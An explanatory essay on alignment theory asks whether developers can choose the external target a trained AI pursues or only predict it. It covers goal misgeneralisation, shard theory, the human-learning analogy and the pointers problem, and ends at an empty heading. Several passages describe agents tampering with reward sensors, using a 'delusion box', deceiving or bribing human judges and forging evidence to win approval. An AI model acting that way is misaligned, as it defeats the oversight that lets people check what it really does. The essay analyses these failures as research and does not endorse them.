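# Choosing what an AI system cares about: steering training toward a target versus predicting its result

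## Caring about a target, predicting it and choosing it

Developers train a machine-learning system rather than writing its rules one by one. Training adjusts the system's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs score well by some measure. Besides answering questions, the trained system may act over many steps to bring about some state of the world. The principal is the person or organisation that trains the system and wants to decide which state that is. Predicting what a training process will make a system pursue is a separate ability from choosing a target in advance and finding a training process that makes a system pursue it. Someone can have either ability without the other.

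A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation a system may meet. In a modern system the rule is a neural network, and changing the weights changes the policy. A loss is a number that measures how far the system's outputs are from the ones the developer wanted, and training lowers it step by step. A reward is a number that scores what the system did, with higher scores being better. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, and fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. None of these definitions includes a goal. Training uses loss and reward to change the weights, and what the resulting policy pursues has to be established separately.

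### Caring as a pattern of behaviour

An external target is a thing or state in the world that a system acts to bring about, as opposed to its own reward or sensory input. Caring about a target, in this sense, is a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. For example, suppose a robot learns to collect diamonds. In training, whenever it gets a diamond, it also receives reward and its camera shows a diamond. A tester then builds situations in which these three things no longer happen together. The robot cares about diamonds if it keeps getting them in those situations, even when it has to give up reward or the sight of a diamond on its camera.

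*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the true utility of a state s of the world, written u\*(s), from the reward an agent receives. The agent observes only the reward r = d(u\*(s)), where d is a function that is itself part of the state and may distort the signal. As long as d does not distort the signal, maximising r and maximising u\* call for the same actions, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which of them it is doing. The two objectives diverge once some action can change d.

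Researchers have described situations in which reward differs from the target and others in which appearances do. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells an example of the first kind, in which an agent on a grid should gather diamonds, but certain tiles switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that wants reward has a reason to step on the tile that changes the reward for rocks and then pick up whatever is nearest, while an agent that cares about diamonds does not. Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" is an example of the second kind, because it rewrites the agent's observations before they arrive. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains why a reward-maximising agent would use the box. The agent gets a constant reward of 1 with the box and some lower average r without it. If p is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, using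 it is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 83% for r = 0.8, and exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) state the behavioural approach statistically. They compare how probable a system's path would be if a reward-maximiser had produced it, averaged over many candidate rewards, with how probable it would be under a fixed policy with no aim. If the reward-maximiser explains the path better, the system counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule gives each candidate reward a probability.

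This way of attributing goals has known weaknesses. The robot may miss the diamonds because it is clumsy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure can reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, objecting that behavioural measures depend on what the experimenter has already assumed in formalising goals and agents (it also finds problems with reading goals off a model's internal states). That seems right, so a verdict about a system's goal holds only relative to the rival targets considered and the situations tested. Someone can still check the claim "It goes for diamonds, and not for reward or camera images, in the forty kinds of cave we tried", and this is the kind of claim that matters to a principal who worries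 about what the system will do.

### A correct reward and a wrong target

A system can pass this test for some external target and still pursue the wrong one. Sometimes the cause is reward misspecification, which means that the reward itself favors something other than what the principal intended. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists three forms. Suppose a company trains a self-driving taxi. If the reward rightly counts speed and safety but gives speed too much weight, the error is misweighting. If it counts star ratings when the company meant comfort, the error is ontological, since the reward represents the same concept by different properties. If it measures the right things but only on motorways, the error is one of scope.

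Goal misgeneralisation can happen without such a fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it by two conditions on a system's behaviour in a new setting. First, the system has the capabilities the intended goal requires, which they take to mean that it would perform the task well after a little tuning. Second, its behaviour without that tuning is consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the system to have a "desire" or an inner representation of a goal.

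Their running example comes from a simulated 3D world full of obstacles. An agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes between episodes and isn't given to the agent at the start. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to get the order right by following it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, avoiding the obstacles competently but incurring penalties, even though its inputs included its past reward. The reward was correctly specified. But while the expert bot was present, visiting the spheres in the correct order and following the partner led to the same path, and so earned the same reward.

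The general reason, according to Shah and colleagues, is that two settings of a network's weights can score equally well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it learns more readily) and on chance, such as the random initial weights. A correct reward only rules out targets that would have scored poorly in training.

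This failure differs from incompetence. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck near the top of the map. That hurt its score less, because idle or random behaviour usually earns 0 or 1 in this world, while following the wrong bot earns a heavily negative total. The usual remedies for incompetence may not help when an agent pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of reward. Improving its model of the world makes it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

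### The map from setups to targets

Let x be a complete training setup, including the starting model, the data, the reward or loss, the order in which everything arrives, and the random seed. Let T(x) be the external target of the resulting system, or "none" if the system pursues only its own reward or nothing in particular. T depends on how learning works, so knowing x in full is not enough to know T(x). Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup", and targets may well be no easier to predict.

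Predictability is how well someone can forecast T(x) before running x. Perfect predictability means knowing T. Steerability also depends on a budget and a set G of targets that the principal might want. For each g in G, there must be a setup x within the budget with T(x) = g, and the principal must be able to find it. A target is reachable if such a setup exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Predictability and steerability both come in degrees, but some alignment researchers claim that no known method gives any steerability for targets in the outside world.

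Which target the principal ought to want is a separate question. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes the usual division between working out how to align an AI "to anything at all" and deciding what to align it to. Steerability belongs to the first part. Juggins finds the division unsatisfying, partly because some targets are more practical to implement than others. A principal who learns which targets are reachable may therefore have to revise G.

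In a toy case, a principal wants to be able to produce targets A, B, C and D, and designs one setup for each. An outside observer who understands the learning process predicts the results.

| Setup | Designed to produce | Observer's forecast | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | A | A |
| 3 | C | A | A |
| 4 | D | D | D |

The observer is right four times out of four, so prediction is 100%. The principal gets the intended target twice, so steering is 50%. If the principal now hires the observer, the principal can use the forecasts to skip setups 2 and 3, but still can't get B or C, because none of the four setups leads to either. If the principal can't run any other setups, even perfect knowledge of T would only let the principal know that B and C are unreachable.

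Suppose instead that the four setups produced B, C, D and A. Every setup misses its intended target, so steering as first attempted is 0%. But a principal with the observer's knowledge can run setup 4 to get A or setup 1 to get B, which raises steering to 100% without changing the setups. A good forecast therefore lets a principal choose a target only when one of the setups produces it.

Machine teaching, a field that studies how to design training data for a known learner, works on the same problem with simpler targets. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats the learner as a map A that turns a training set D into a model A(D). Among the training sets that A would turn into the desired model, the teacher chooses the one that takes the least effort to teach, or else gets as close to that model as a fixed limit on effort allows. In one example, the learner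 fits a straight line through the origin. Suppose the teacher wants a slope of 2. An ordinary least-squares learner needs only one example on the line, input 1 with answer 2. A ridge-regression learner shrinks its estimates towards zero, and with the shrinkage weight set to 1 it turns that same example into a slope of 1. A teacher who knows this shows it input 1 with answer 4, which is not on the target line, and the learner arrives at a slope of 2.

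The same learner also illustrates the reverse case, steering without a good forecast. Suppose a teacher wants a slope of 2 but wrongly believes that the learner does not shrink anything. The teacher shows answer 2, forecasts a slope of 2, and measures 1. It tries answer 3, forecasts 3, and measures 1.5. It then tries 4, forecasts 4, and measures 2. The teacher reaches the target even though all three forecasts were wrong. In the general approach, which Zhu and colleagues call model-free, the teacher treats the student as a black box and adjusts the data based only on how unsatisfactory each result is.

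Much of current AI development looks like this. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes it as guess-and-check, in which developers train, evaluate, change the setup and train again. Goodfire sells an alternative, tools for reading and shaping what a network learns during training, so it has an interest in making current practice sound crude. It objects that control within a single run is open-loop, meaning that nothing measured during the run is used to correct it. But developers do make corrections between runs, and the toy teacher shows that this can be enough.

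Trial and error is enough for the slope because the teacher could measure it exactly after every attempt. It may not be enough for a target, which a principal has to infer from behaviour. If the test cannot separate the intended target from a proxy (something that went along with it during training and that the system can learn in its place), the search may stop at the proxy while the principal thinks it has succeeded. Attempts also cost money, and a failed attempt with a sufficiently capable system might do damage before anyone can correct it. Finally, none of the four setups in the table produces target B, so searching through them cannot find it.

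### Reachable, controllable, producible

Control theory, the mathematics of using inputs to drive a system to a desired condition, has long separated what is possible from how to do it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies its definitions to generative models. The reachable set of a starting state contains every output that some sequence of inputs can produce in a given number of steps. The system is controllable on a set of outputs if every starting state can reach all of them. The paper leaves aside controller design, which is the question of how to choose the inputs.

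In training, the starting state is the model that training begins from, the input is the rest of the setup, and the output is the target. A target can be reachable from one starting model and not from another. A principal who will only train one model needs reachability, while one who changes models every year needs something closer to controllability. Even controllability would not guarantee that last year's recipe works on the new model.

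Cheng and colleagues also prove how many samples it takes to map a reachable set. Their formula gives 42 for four possible outcomes at 95% confidence, if one accepts missing any outcome that fewer than one in ten sampled inputs would produce. They ran their own experiments with prompts, where 42 samples take almost no compute, and found that language and image models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. Forty-two training runs are feasible for a small model, but not for most principals with a large one. The bound also doesn't cover unusual setups that random sampling rarely hits, which may be the ones a steering principal is looking for.

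Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, similarly distinguish what a generative model can produce from what a user can get out of it. They split the user's shortfall into a producibility gap, between the best output imaginable and the best the model can produce, and a steerability gap, between the best the model can produce and what the user ends up with. To measure the steerability gap alone, they needed a goal the model could certainly produce, so they showed a person an image the model had already made and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it in five prompts.

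People did badly across ten image models. Raters found their attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time, and the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A language model also rewrote each person's first prompt without seeing the goal or any result. With the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved between their first and best attempts, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87%. Much of the apparent correction therefore came from having several attempts, and the same may be true when a developer reports that iterating on a training setup worked. The improvement more than doubled with an interface where users picked from suggested images and reinforcement learning had tuned the suggestions.

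Vafa and colleagues use "steerability" only for how well a user can find the best output a model can produce. They note that a model with only one possible output is perfectly steerable by this measure, because the user always gets the best it can do. For a principal, steerability must also include reachability, because a training process that produces target A whatever its inputs is useless to a principal who wants target B.

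Both studies also experiment on finished models, but a principal needs to steer a model through training. A prompt draws on behaviour that the weights already allow, and it affects the model only while it is present. Training changes the weights, and the principal needs the resulting system to pursue the chosen target even when nobody prompts it to. Feedback is also harder to get. A user can compare two images side by side and see how much they differ, whereas a principal has to build situations in which reward, appearance and target call for different behaviour, and then watch what the system does.

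## What human learning shows about whether targets can be chosen

People learn partly from reward, and they end up caring about things outside their heads, such as children, friends, pets and football clubs. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this should encourage someone who wants to choose what an AI system cares about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list in 2022 of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues there that nobody knows how to use losses, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goal point at particular things in its environment. Developers can at best aim training at functions of the data the system receives. For example, a developer can reward a robot whenever a webcam shows a tidy room, but nobody knows a test on webcam images that guarantees the people outside the frame are safe.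 Rewards from human judges have the same weakness, since a system can earn them by deceiving or replacing the judges.

Yudkowsky denies that anyone knows how to decide in advance what a system will care about, though he says that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle. He allows that a system may come to have a goal about something in its environment by accident. His example is humans, who ended up caring at least partly about their surroundings, along with having many motives directed at their own inner states. A mother who loves her daughter is therefore not a counterexample, because her love doesn't show that anyone knows how to choose its object in advance.

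He supports this pessimism with a comparison to evolution. For a very long time, natural selection favoured only what raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. Yet humans want food, sex and the welfare of their children, and they use contraception even though it can lower their fitness. In an edited chat transcript with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, Yudkowsky attributes this to our ancestors not knowing what led to fitness. He argues that a mutation that makes an organism dislike rotten food is much more likely to arise than one that gives it both the aim of fitness and the knowledge of how rotten food affects fitness.

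That explanation also limits the comparison. An AI system that has read a great deal of text may have a concept of its developers' target before anyone starts to reward it, whereas no early human had a concept of genetic fitness. Evolution also could not forecast that humans would want sex without children, so it could not change the setup to prevent it. The case shows that a consistent criterion can shape a mind for a very long time without becoming its goal, but it is weaker evidence about what a designer who can make forecasts could do.

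### Learning within a lifetime

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, replied in 2022 that people should look instead at how each person's values form. Evolution produced a learning process rather than the values themselves, and that process builds the values during the person's life. The genome contains no description of a particular woman's daughter, yet the woman comes to love her daughter and would usually refuse a pleasant delusion if accepting it meant the girl would die. Some mechanism produces this kind of love in billions of people. Turner and Pope argue that researchers should find out what the mechanism is, because the question is sure to have an answer.

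Some critics object that AI systems will not go through human evolution. Defenders of the argument reply that aeroplanes did not evolve either, yet engineers who worked out the principles of flight built machines that carry far more than any bird. Other critics point out that people often care little about much weaker beings, such as farm animals, and that someone who could always destroy the opposition might never learn to care about anyone. The defenders reply that many parents love children who are entirely in their power and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals. They see this variation among people as grounds for optimism. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, so a modest push might have a large effect.

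I would be a mistake to read that number as a measure of how easy it is to produce such a person.

 

Someone can pick a caring person out of a crowd without knowing what made that person different, but a designer needs to know. Turner and Pope say they want to understand value formation well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds (Turner later drafted a training plan for this), or to adjust the process and get one that presses green buttons forever. That would be full steerability, which nobody has for humans.

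They call their own account of the mechanism shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. Suppose someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to favour the friendship in situations where it matters.

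*shard theory is it true for humans* retells the theory's best-known example, a baby who enjoys juice. The baby first learns to grab at a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and then to model where a pouch might be. Searching, unlike grabbing, requires some representation of a pouch that is out of sight, so by that stage reward is strengthening plans about an object in the baby's model of the world. The baby doesn't need a concept of reward for this to work. When several shards are active, they in effect bid for and against plans. Neuroscientists describe a similar arrangement in the lamprey, a jawless fish, where brain regions for fleeing, mating and tracking prey send competing signals and the strongest one controls the muscles. That makes the bidding plausible, but it doesn't show that human values form as the juice example suggests.

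The overview *Shard Theory* describes the research programme's aim as explaining the systematic relationships between reinforcement schedules and learned values, which is the map T from training setups to targets. A finished theory would therefore provide predictability, though not necessarily steerability. The current version is far from this. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo complains that it is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis" and mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. His complaint seems fair as far as prediction goes. Nobody can use shard theory to calculate, for example, how many smiles it takes to form a friendship, and one defender concedes that it is hard to test because a person's shards depend sensitively on past reinforcement. With that sensitivity, a designer could greatly change the result by changing the training, but would have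 little idea which changes would produce the target.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) offers a rival to shard theory's account of the same facts. It proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people acquire through prediction, largely of language, and that low-level reward signals help connect these concepts to behaviour. The essay describes itself as almost certainly wrong in many respects. The difference matters to anyone who wants to choose a target, because under shard theory the main way to shape values would be through which events bring reward and when, while under the linguistic account it would be through what the learner hears and reads. A mother's love for her daughter is compatible with both accounts, so a designer cannot use that example to choose between the two methods.

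### What genes contribute

Turner and Pope assume that most brain circuits start out more or less random and that learning shapes them, guided by crude reward circuitry that the genes specify. In a critique of their shard theory, an evolutionary psychologist objects that this gives inheritance too small a role. If genes determine much of the outcome, copying the learning process without them may not give the same result.

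The evidence comes largely from twins. Identical twins share almost all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes are a likely reason. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. A simple estimate of it is twice the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If those correlations are 0.50 and 0.25, the estimate is 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50. A 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 0.49. According to the critique, the heritability of political values is about 40%, and moral intuitions, religiosity and concern for others are also heritable.

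These figures show that genes influence what people value. However, heritability measures differences between people, and Turner and Pope's argument rests on something people have in common. For example, people grow two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is low because most of the variation comes from accidents and surgery. Twin correlations therefore can't show whether genes are essential to the fact that nearly everyone cares about somebody, or hardly matter to it.

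Heritability also doesn't show that genes specify a value directly. Mathematical ability is heritable, but presumably no gene contains algebra. A defender of shard theory suggests that genes instead adjust how readily certain brain regions learn. The critique counters that heritability often rises with age, when one might expect experience to matter more than genes. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. But older children also choose more of their own surroundings, so a small inherited difference can grow through learning.

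Turner and Pope give their own argument for a limited genetic role. They say the genome can't wire up a fear of death directly, because the concept of death forms through learning and has no predictable location in the brain. The critique replies that by this reasoning genes could not build a spine either. But a spine grows in a place that development fixes in advance, and a learned concept may not. Genes could still favour a fear of death indirectly, for instance through reactions to pain, heights or corpses, and the twin evidence gives some reason to think such indirect routes matter.

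### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught"

Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss a child whose parents punish them for stealing. The child could learn the intended rule, "don't steal", or the wrong one, "don't get caught stealing". Both fit the training, because following either would have avoided every punishment. Most children still acquire some real aversion to theft, and Alexander asks why an AI punished for stealing wouldn't do the same.

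He offers an explanation that relies only on learning. When a five-year-old takes a cookie and expects to get away with it, the parents find out anyway, so "don't steal unless you can hide it" works no better for the child than "never steal". The child settles on the simpler rule, stops stealing, and therefore never discovers that theft has become easier. If this is right, a designer might get the intended rule by training a system while it is still too weak to benefit from the proxy.

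Yudkowsky accepts that learning can get stuck like this. A child might learn never to press a red button, and so never find out that it is harmless when pressed together with a blue one. But he thinks humans have built-in machinery specifically for dealing with theft and cheating. One piece of evidence is the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers, and much better when the same logical problem is about catching a cheat. This suggests built-in machinery, but it does not settle how much of the skill is innate, because people also get far more practice with social rules than with rules about cards.

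Yudkowsky compares upbringing to cold weather that makes an animal grow a thicker coat. The instructions for growing fur are in the animal, which needs more built-in machinery to grow a coat in response to cold than to grow one regardless. Another species in the same cold may grow none. He thinks a good childhood similarly activates parts that humans already carry, and that the Soviet attempt to raise a "New Soviet Human" failed because humans have no parts that would produce one. The Soviet case is a poor experiment, with no control group and many other things going wrong, and Yudkowsky himself calls this answer "facile". But the analogy does show an important limit on steering, since someone who controls the temperature can choose how thick the coat grows but cannot make the animal grow feathers.

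Yudkowsky uses the size of the genome to estimate how much could be built into the brain. Three billion base pairs with four possibilities each come to 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring, 7.5 megabytes remain for about 100 trillion synapses. That is one bit for every 1.7 million synapses, so the genes cannot specify connections one by one. Turner and Pope can use this estimate to argue that learning must supply nearly all the detail, while Yudkowsky can argue that a few megabytes leave room for compact tricks. He suggests that empathy is one such trick, because a brain that already predicts other people by imitating their states needs only a small addition to feel some of what it imagines they feel. He admits that nobody can explain how genes build this.

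Alexander then asks whether an engineer could take a blob of computation with the brain's structural parameters, give it a child's experiences, and have it learn "don't steal". He expects the answer to be yes, almost by definition. Yudkowsky says the answer is obviously no, but he is imagining gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and he remarks that a childhood isn't even in the right format for it. Both can be right because they are imagining different setups. An exact copy of the starting brain, the learning rule and the experience should give the same range of results, but a large network that starts from random weights and learns by another rule may not. Alexander comes to see that evolution and childhood are separate stages with separate algorithms in humans, whereas in the AI systems they are discussing, a single process has to do what both stages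 do.

Lessons that give humans certain values may not produce the same values in a different learner. Yudkowsky stresses how much evolution differs from gradient descent, which also weakens his use of evolution as a warning about AI training.

### How strong the human evidence is

The human case could still be evidence that trained systems care about the outside world. In an online exchange, a defender of Turner and Pope's argument and a sceptic tried to work out how strong that evidence is. The defender reasons that humans learn by reinforcement and care about many real things, as one would expect if reinforcement learning tends to produce such caring. The sceptic replies that evolution could have selected for a particular kind of reinforcement learning, and could have added other mechanisms until humans cared about the world.

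Let W be the hypothesis that agents trained by reinforcement usually come to care about things in the outside world, and R the hypothesis that they usually come to care about reward. Let E be the observation that humans care about things in the outside world. By Bayes' rule, observing E multiplies the odds of W against R by the likelihood ratio P(E | W) / P(E | R). Since P(E | W) cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / P(E | R). How strongly E can favor W therefore depends on how likely humans would be to care about the outside world even if R were true.

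| P(E given R) | Largest possible ratio | Highest probability of W, starting from 50% | Highest probability of W, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 56% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 71% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 83% | 36% |

The sceptic uses 0.8 as an illustration and thinks the real effect is even smaller, because human learning differs from neural network training in many other ways. The defender estimates about 0.2. An ancestor who cared only about the pleasant feelings that come from eating bread and raising a son would behave much like someone who cared about the bread and the son, as long as eating bread and raising the son were the best way to get those feelings. Natural selection would then have done little to replace reward-seekers.

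The sceptic asks whether such a person would die for the son. The defender says probably not, and concedes that this counts somewhat against the low estimate of 0.2. If the estimate rose to 0.4, the best case, starting from even odds, would fall from 83% to 71%. Addictions also count against the low estimate, since a reward-seeker has more reason to look for shortcuts that leave the son out. A figure well above 0.2 therefore seems reasonable, which makes the human case modest evidence for W.

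Even if W is very likely, that doesn't show that a designer can choose the target, because W is only the hypothesis that trained agents usually care about something outside themselves, whatever it is. Human learning probably provides almost no evidence about whether a designer could choose that thing (a likelihood ratio close to 1), since humans came about without a designer and would look much the same whether or not one could have picked their values. Human learning does rule out one way steering could fail, which is that no learner can care about anything outside itself, but Yudkowsky never claimed that.

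### What people can already choose

People can predict some of the broad categories of things that others will come to care about, but they are much worse at predicting particular friends, causes or hobbies. Midwives don't need a theory of the brain to predict that most new parents will come to love their baby, because they have watched a great many people go through the same experience. A developer with a new kind of AI system has no such record of earlier cases.

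People also steer one another to some extent. An adoption agency decides which child a couple will raise, and the couple usually comes to love that child. The agency has chosen in advance a particular thing outside the couple for them to care about, and has made them care about it by changing their experience. But it relies on the couple's existing readiness to love a child in their care, and could not produce the same devotion to an arbitrary object by placing it in their home. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of built-in parts. It also supports Turner and Pope, because the couple's genes contain nothing about that particular child, whom they come to love through experience.

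Upbringing is a more ambitious attempt to steer, and the twin studies offer some evidence about how well it works. The correlations used to calculate heritability also give a rough estimate of the effect of growing up in the same family, which is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one. In the example above, this is 2 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0. The 2015 meta-analysis found that the shared family environment had a negligible effect on most traits. This suggests that parents may have little ability to settle their children's values by running the household in a certain way.

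However, the estimate covers only influences that make siblings more alike, and only within the range of homes studied, so it doesn't measure what an untried method of upbringing could do. A child's first language depends almost entirely on the people around the child, which shows how strong an effect surroundings can have when they differ enough. A developer can vary an AI system's experience far more than any parent can vary a child's, and can repeat the attempt from the same starting point. But the developer, unlike the parent, doesn't begin with a learner already disposed to care about people, so the developer has to supply both the readiness to care and the object of that care, and must first be able to say what the object is.

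## Specifying a target in the outside world

Alignment researchers often use "make diamonds" as a test case because it avoids disputes about what people value. Chemists agree that a diamond is a carbon crystal in which each atom bonds to four others in a fixed pattern. If a principal can't turn even this definition into something a training process can use, they probably can't do so for "look after people" either.

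Juggins divides specifying a target into three steps. Someone starts with a high-level idea, writes a detailed specification that other people can read and dispute, and then translates it into a trainable encoding, meaning the data and scores used in training. For diamonds, the first two steps are fairly easy. The specification might include a minimum size and a rule for whether the system gets credit for diamonds that already exist. The encoding is harder because a developer has to compute a reward from data, and ordinary data doesn't include the bonds between atoms.

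Some developers go straight from the idea to the encoding. Juggins gives the example of an early Anthropic assistant that was supposed to be helpful and harmless. Anthropic wrote no detailed specification, so the crowd workers who rated its answers largely decided what the two words meant in practice.

### Images, readings and approval

Suppose a machine puts a stone on a tray. A camera photographs the tray, and a probe tests how well the stone conducts heat, as many jewellers' testers do, because diamond conducts heat extremely well. An inspector approves the stone if the photograph and the reading both look right for diamond. Cubic zirconia is a cheap stone that looks like diamond but conducts heat poorly. Moissanite also looks like diamond, and it conducts heat well enough to pass many of these heat tests.

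| What the machine does | Diamond exists | Camera shows diamond | Probe reads "diamond" | Inspector approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a diamond and puts it on the tray | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Makes a diamond and leaves it in a sealed box | yes | no | no | no |
| Puts cubic zirconia on the tray | no | yes | no | no |
| Puts moissanite on the tray | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tapes a photograph over the lens and rewires the probe | no | yes | yes | yes |
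| Leaves the tray empty and bribes the inspector | no | no | no | yes |

Each of the last four columns describes a different target. If training includes only the situation in the top row, a system pursuing any of the four earns the same reward, so nothing in the data favours diamonds over the other three. Adding a second instrument or a more careful inspector makes some of the mismatches rarer, but the score still depends on evidence about the stone.

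The moissanite and the taped photograph need different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" only for interference with the measurement itself, and treats it as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly specified reward. A better specification, such as one that adds a test of electrical conductivity, can rule out moissanite, but it can't stop a machine that rewires any instrument it is given. The paper argues that developers then need an architecture in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it.

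Protecting the reward signal from tampering isn't enough either. The formal model in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the principal sees the state of the world and issues the correct reward. This suits the paper's example of a chess judge, who can see the whole board and awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But the inspector can't see the crystal lattice, so she will approve moissanite even without tampering.

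### The pointers problem

The inspector wants diamonds, but she can check only photographs and readings. Alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that nearly everything people value is similarly something they can't check directly. He models a person as an agent who chooses the action with the highest expected u(X), where X is a set of variables that describe the world and u(X) is the value of each possible state. Most of these variables are latent, which means that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. For example, a person infers trees, cars and other people's happiness from the light that reaches their eyes.

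People care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, and may never find out. A system that maximised the person's estimate of the friend's happiness could send forged letters.

Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in a country that the news rarely covers. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. For other worlds, the pictures include news broadcasts showing mass graves. The person ranks those worlds low, and the AI concludes that people want to keep mass killings out of the news.

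Wentworth argues that having the person rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, would solve the problem only if the person had unlimited computing power and an accurate model of the world that could represent every action. A medieval farmer, for example, couldn't rank two proposals for genetic engineering, even if the AI described them honestly.

Watching what people do also can't reveal everything they value. Suppose a person's values are a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃), and their choices can affect only X₃. To choose well, they need only compare values of f₃, so an observer could record every decision they make and learn nothing about f₁ or f₂. For example, people care about strangers whose lives they will never affect, but their choices don't show it. Similarly, a jeweller's behaviour doesn't reveal whether diamonds 150 kilometres underground would count towards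 the target, although a powerful diamond-making system might need that information.

In programming, a pointer is a short reference to something stored elsewhere. Wentworth writes that a person's idea of a tree feels, from the inside, like a pointer to something in the world. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, each latent variable in a person's model refers to, either in the world or in another system's model, and to turn the answer into an objective. An AI system could get these variables by adopting the human model, but it would also adopt that model's mistakes. If it keeps its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables.

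### Depression, seen from both sides

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) works through a case in which the two models disagree. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and other symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another, with no hidden condition causing them. For five symptoms, a model that links every pair needs ten links, while a model with one hidden cause needs only five, one from the cause to each symptom. The hidden variable makes the model simpler, so a brain has good reason to use one whether or not it corresponds to anything in the world.

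Demski then asks how an AI that knows all ten links but has no variable for depression could help people who want to be rid of it. Convincing them they were cured would be a failure, and using their simpler model would waste what the AI knows. Wentworth suggests translating human concepts as faithfully as possible into the AI's model. The AI might then take "depression" to mean the total severity of the five symptoms.

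But suppose a drug suppresses all five symptoms for as long as the patient takes it. Someone who believes in a hidden condition can ask whether the depression is still there. That question has no counterpart in the AI's model. Demski objects that a good translation may not exist, and argues that a system should fail gracefully in that case instead of acting on the best translation available.

Demski finds the problem easier to handle from the patients' side. They can't follow the AI's model, but they don't need to share its concepts to form beliefs about whether its estimates track the condition they care about. They may even trust the AI more than themselves, as they might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Demski therefore proposes that an AI should pursue human values using models that, according to human beliefs, accurately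 track the things people care about.

The proposal sensibly describes what a principal should want, but it is hard to turn into a training signal. Demski insists that the AI's estimate should correlate with the true value of the variable and not with people's estimate of it, since an AI that aimed at people's estimate would have a reason to fool them. However, the developer usually has only people's estimates to train on. Suppose doctors diagnose correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes follow a pattern that an AI can learn. Training will favour an AI that reproduces their diagnoses, mistakes included, over one that is always right about the patient, because the first matches every training label and the second matches only 80% of them.

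In a discussion of his essay, Demski describes this as a very general failure, in which a system learns the process that generates the feedback instead of what the feedback was meant to teach. Any method that scores only outputs has this weakness. He suggests also giving feedback on how a system reasons, which requires some access to its reasoning, and not treating any feedback as the final standard.

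### Ghosts and isotopes

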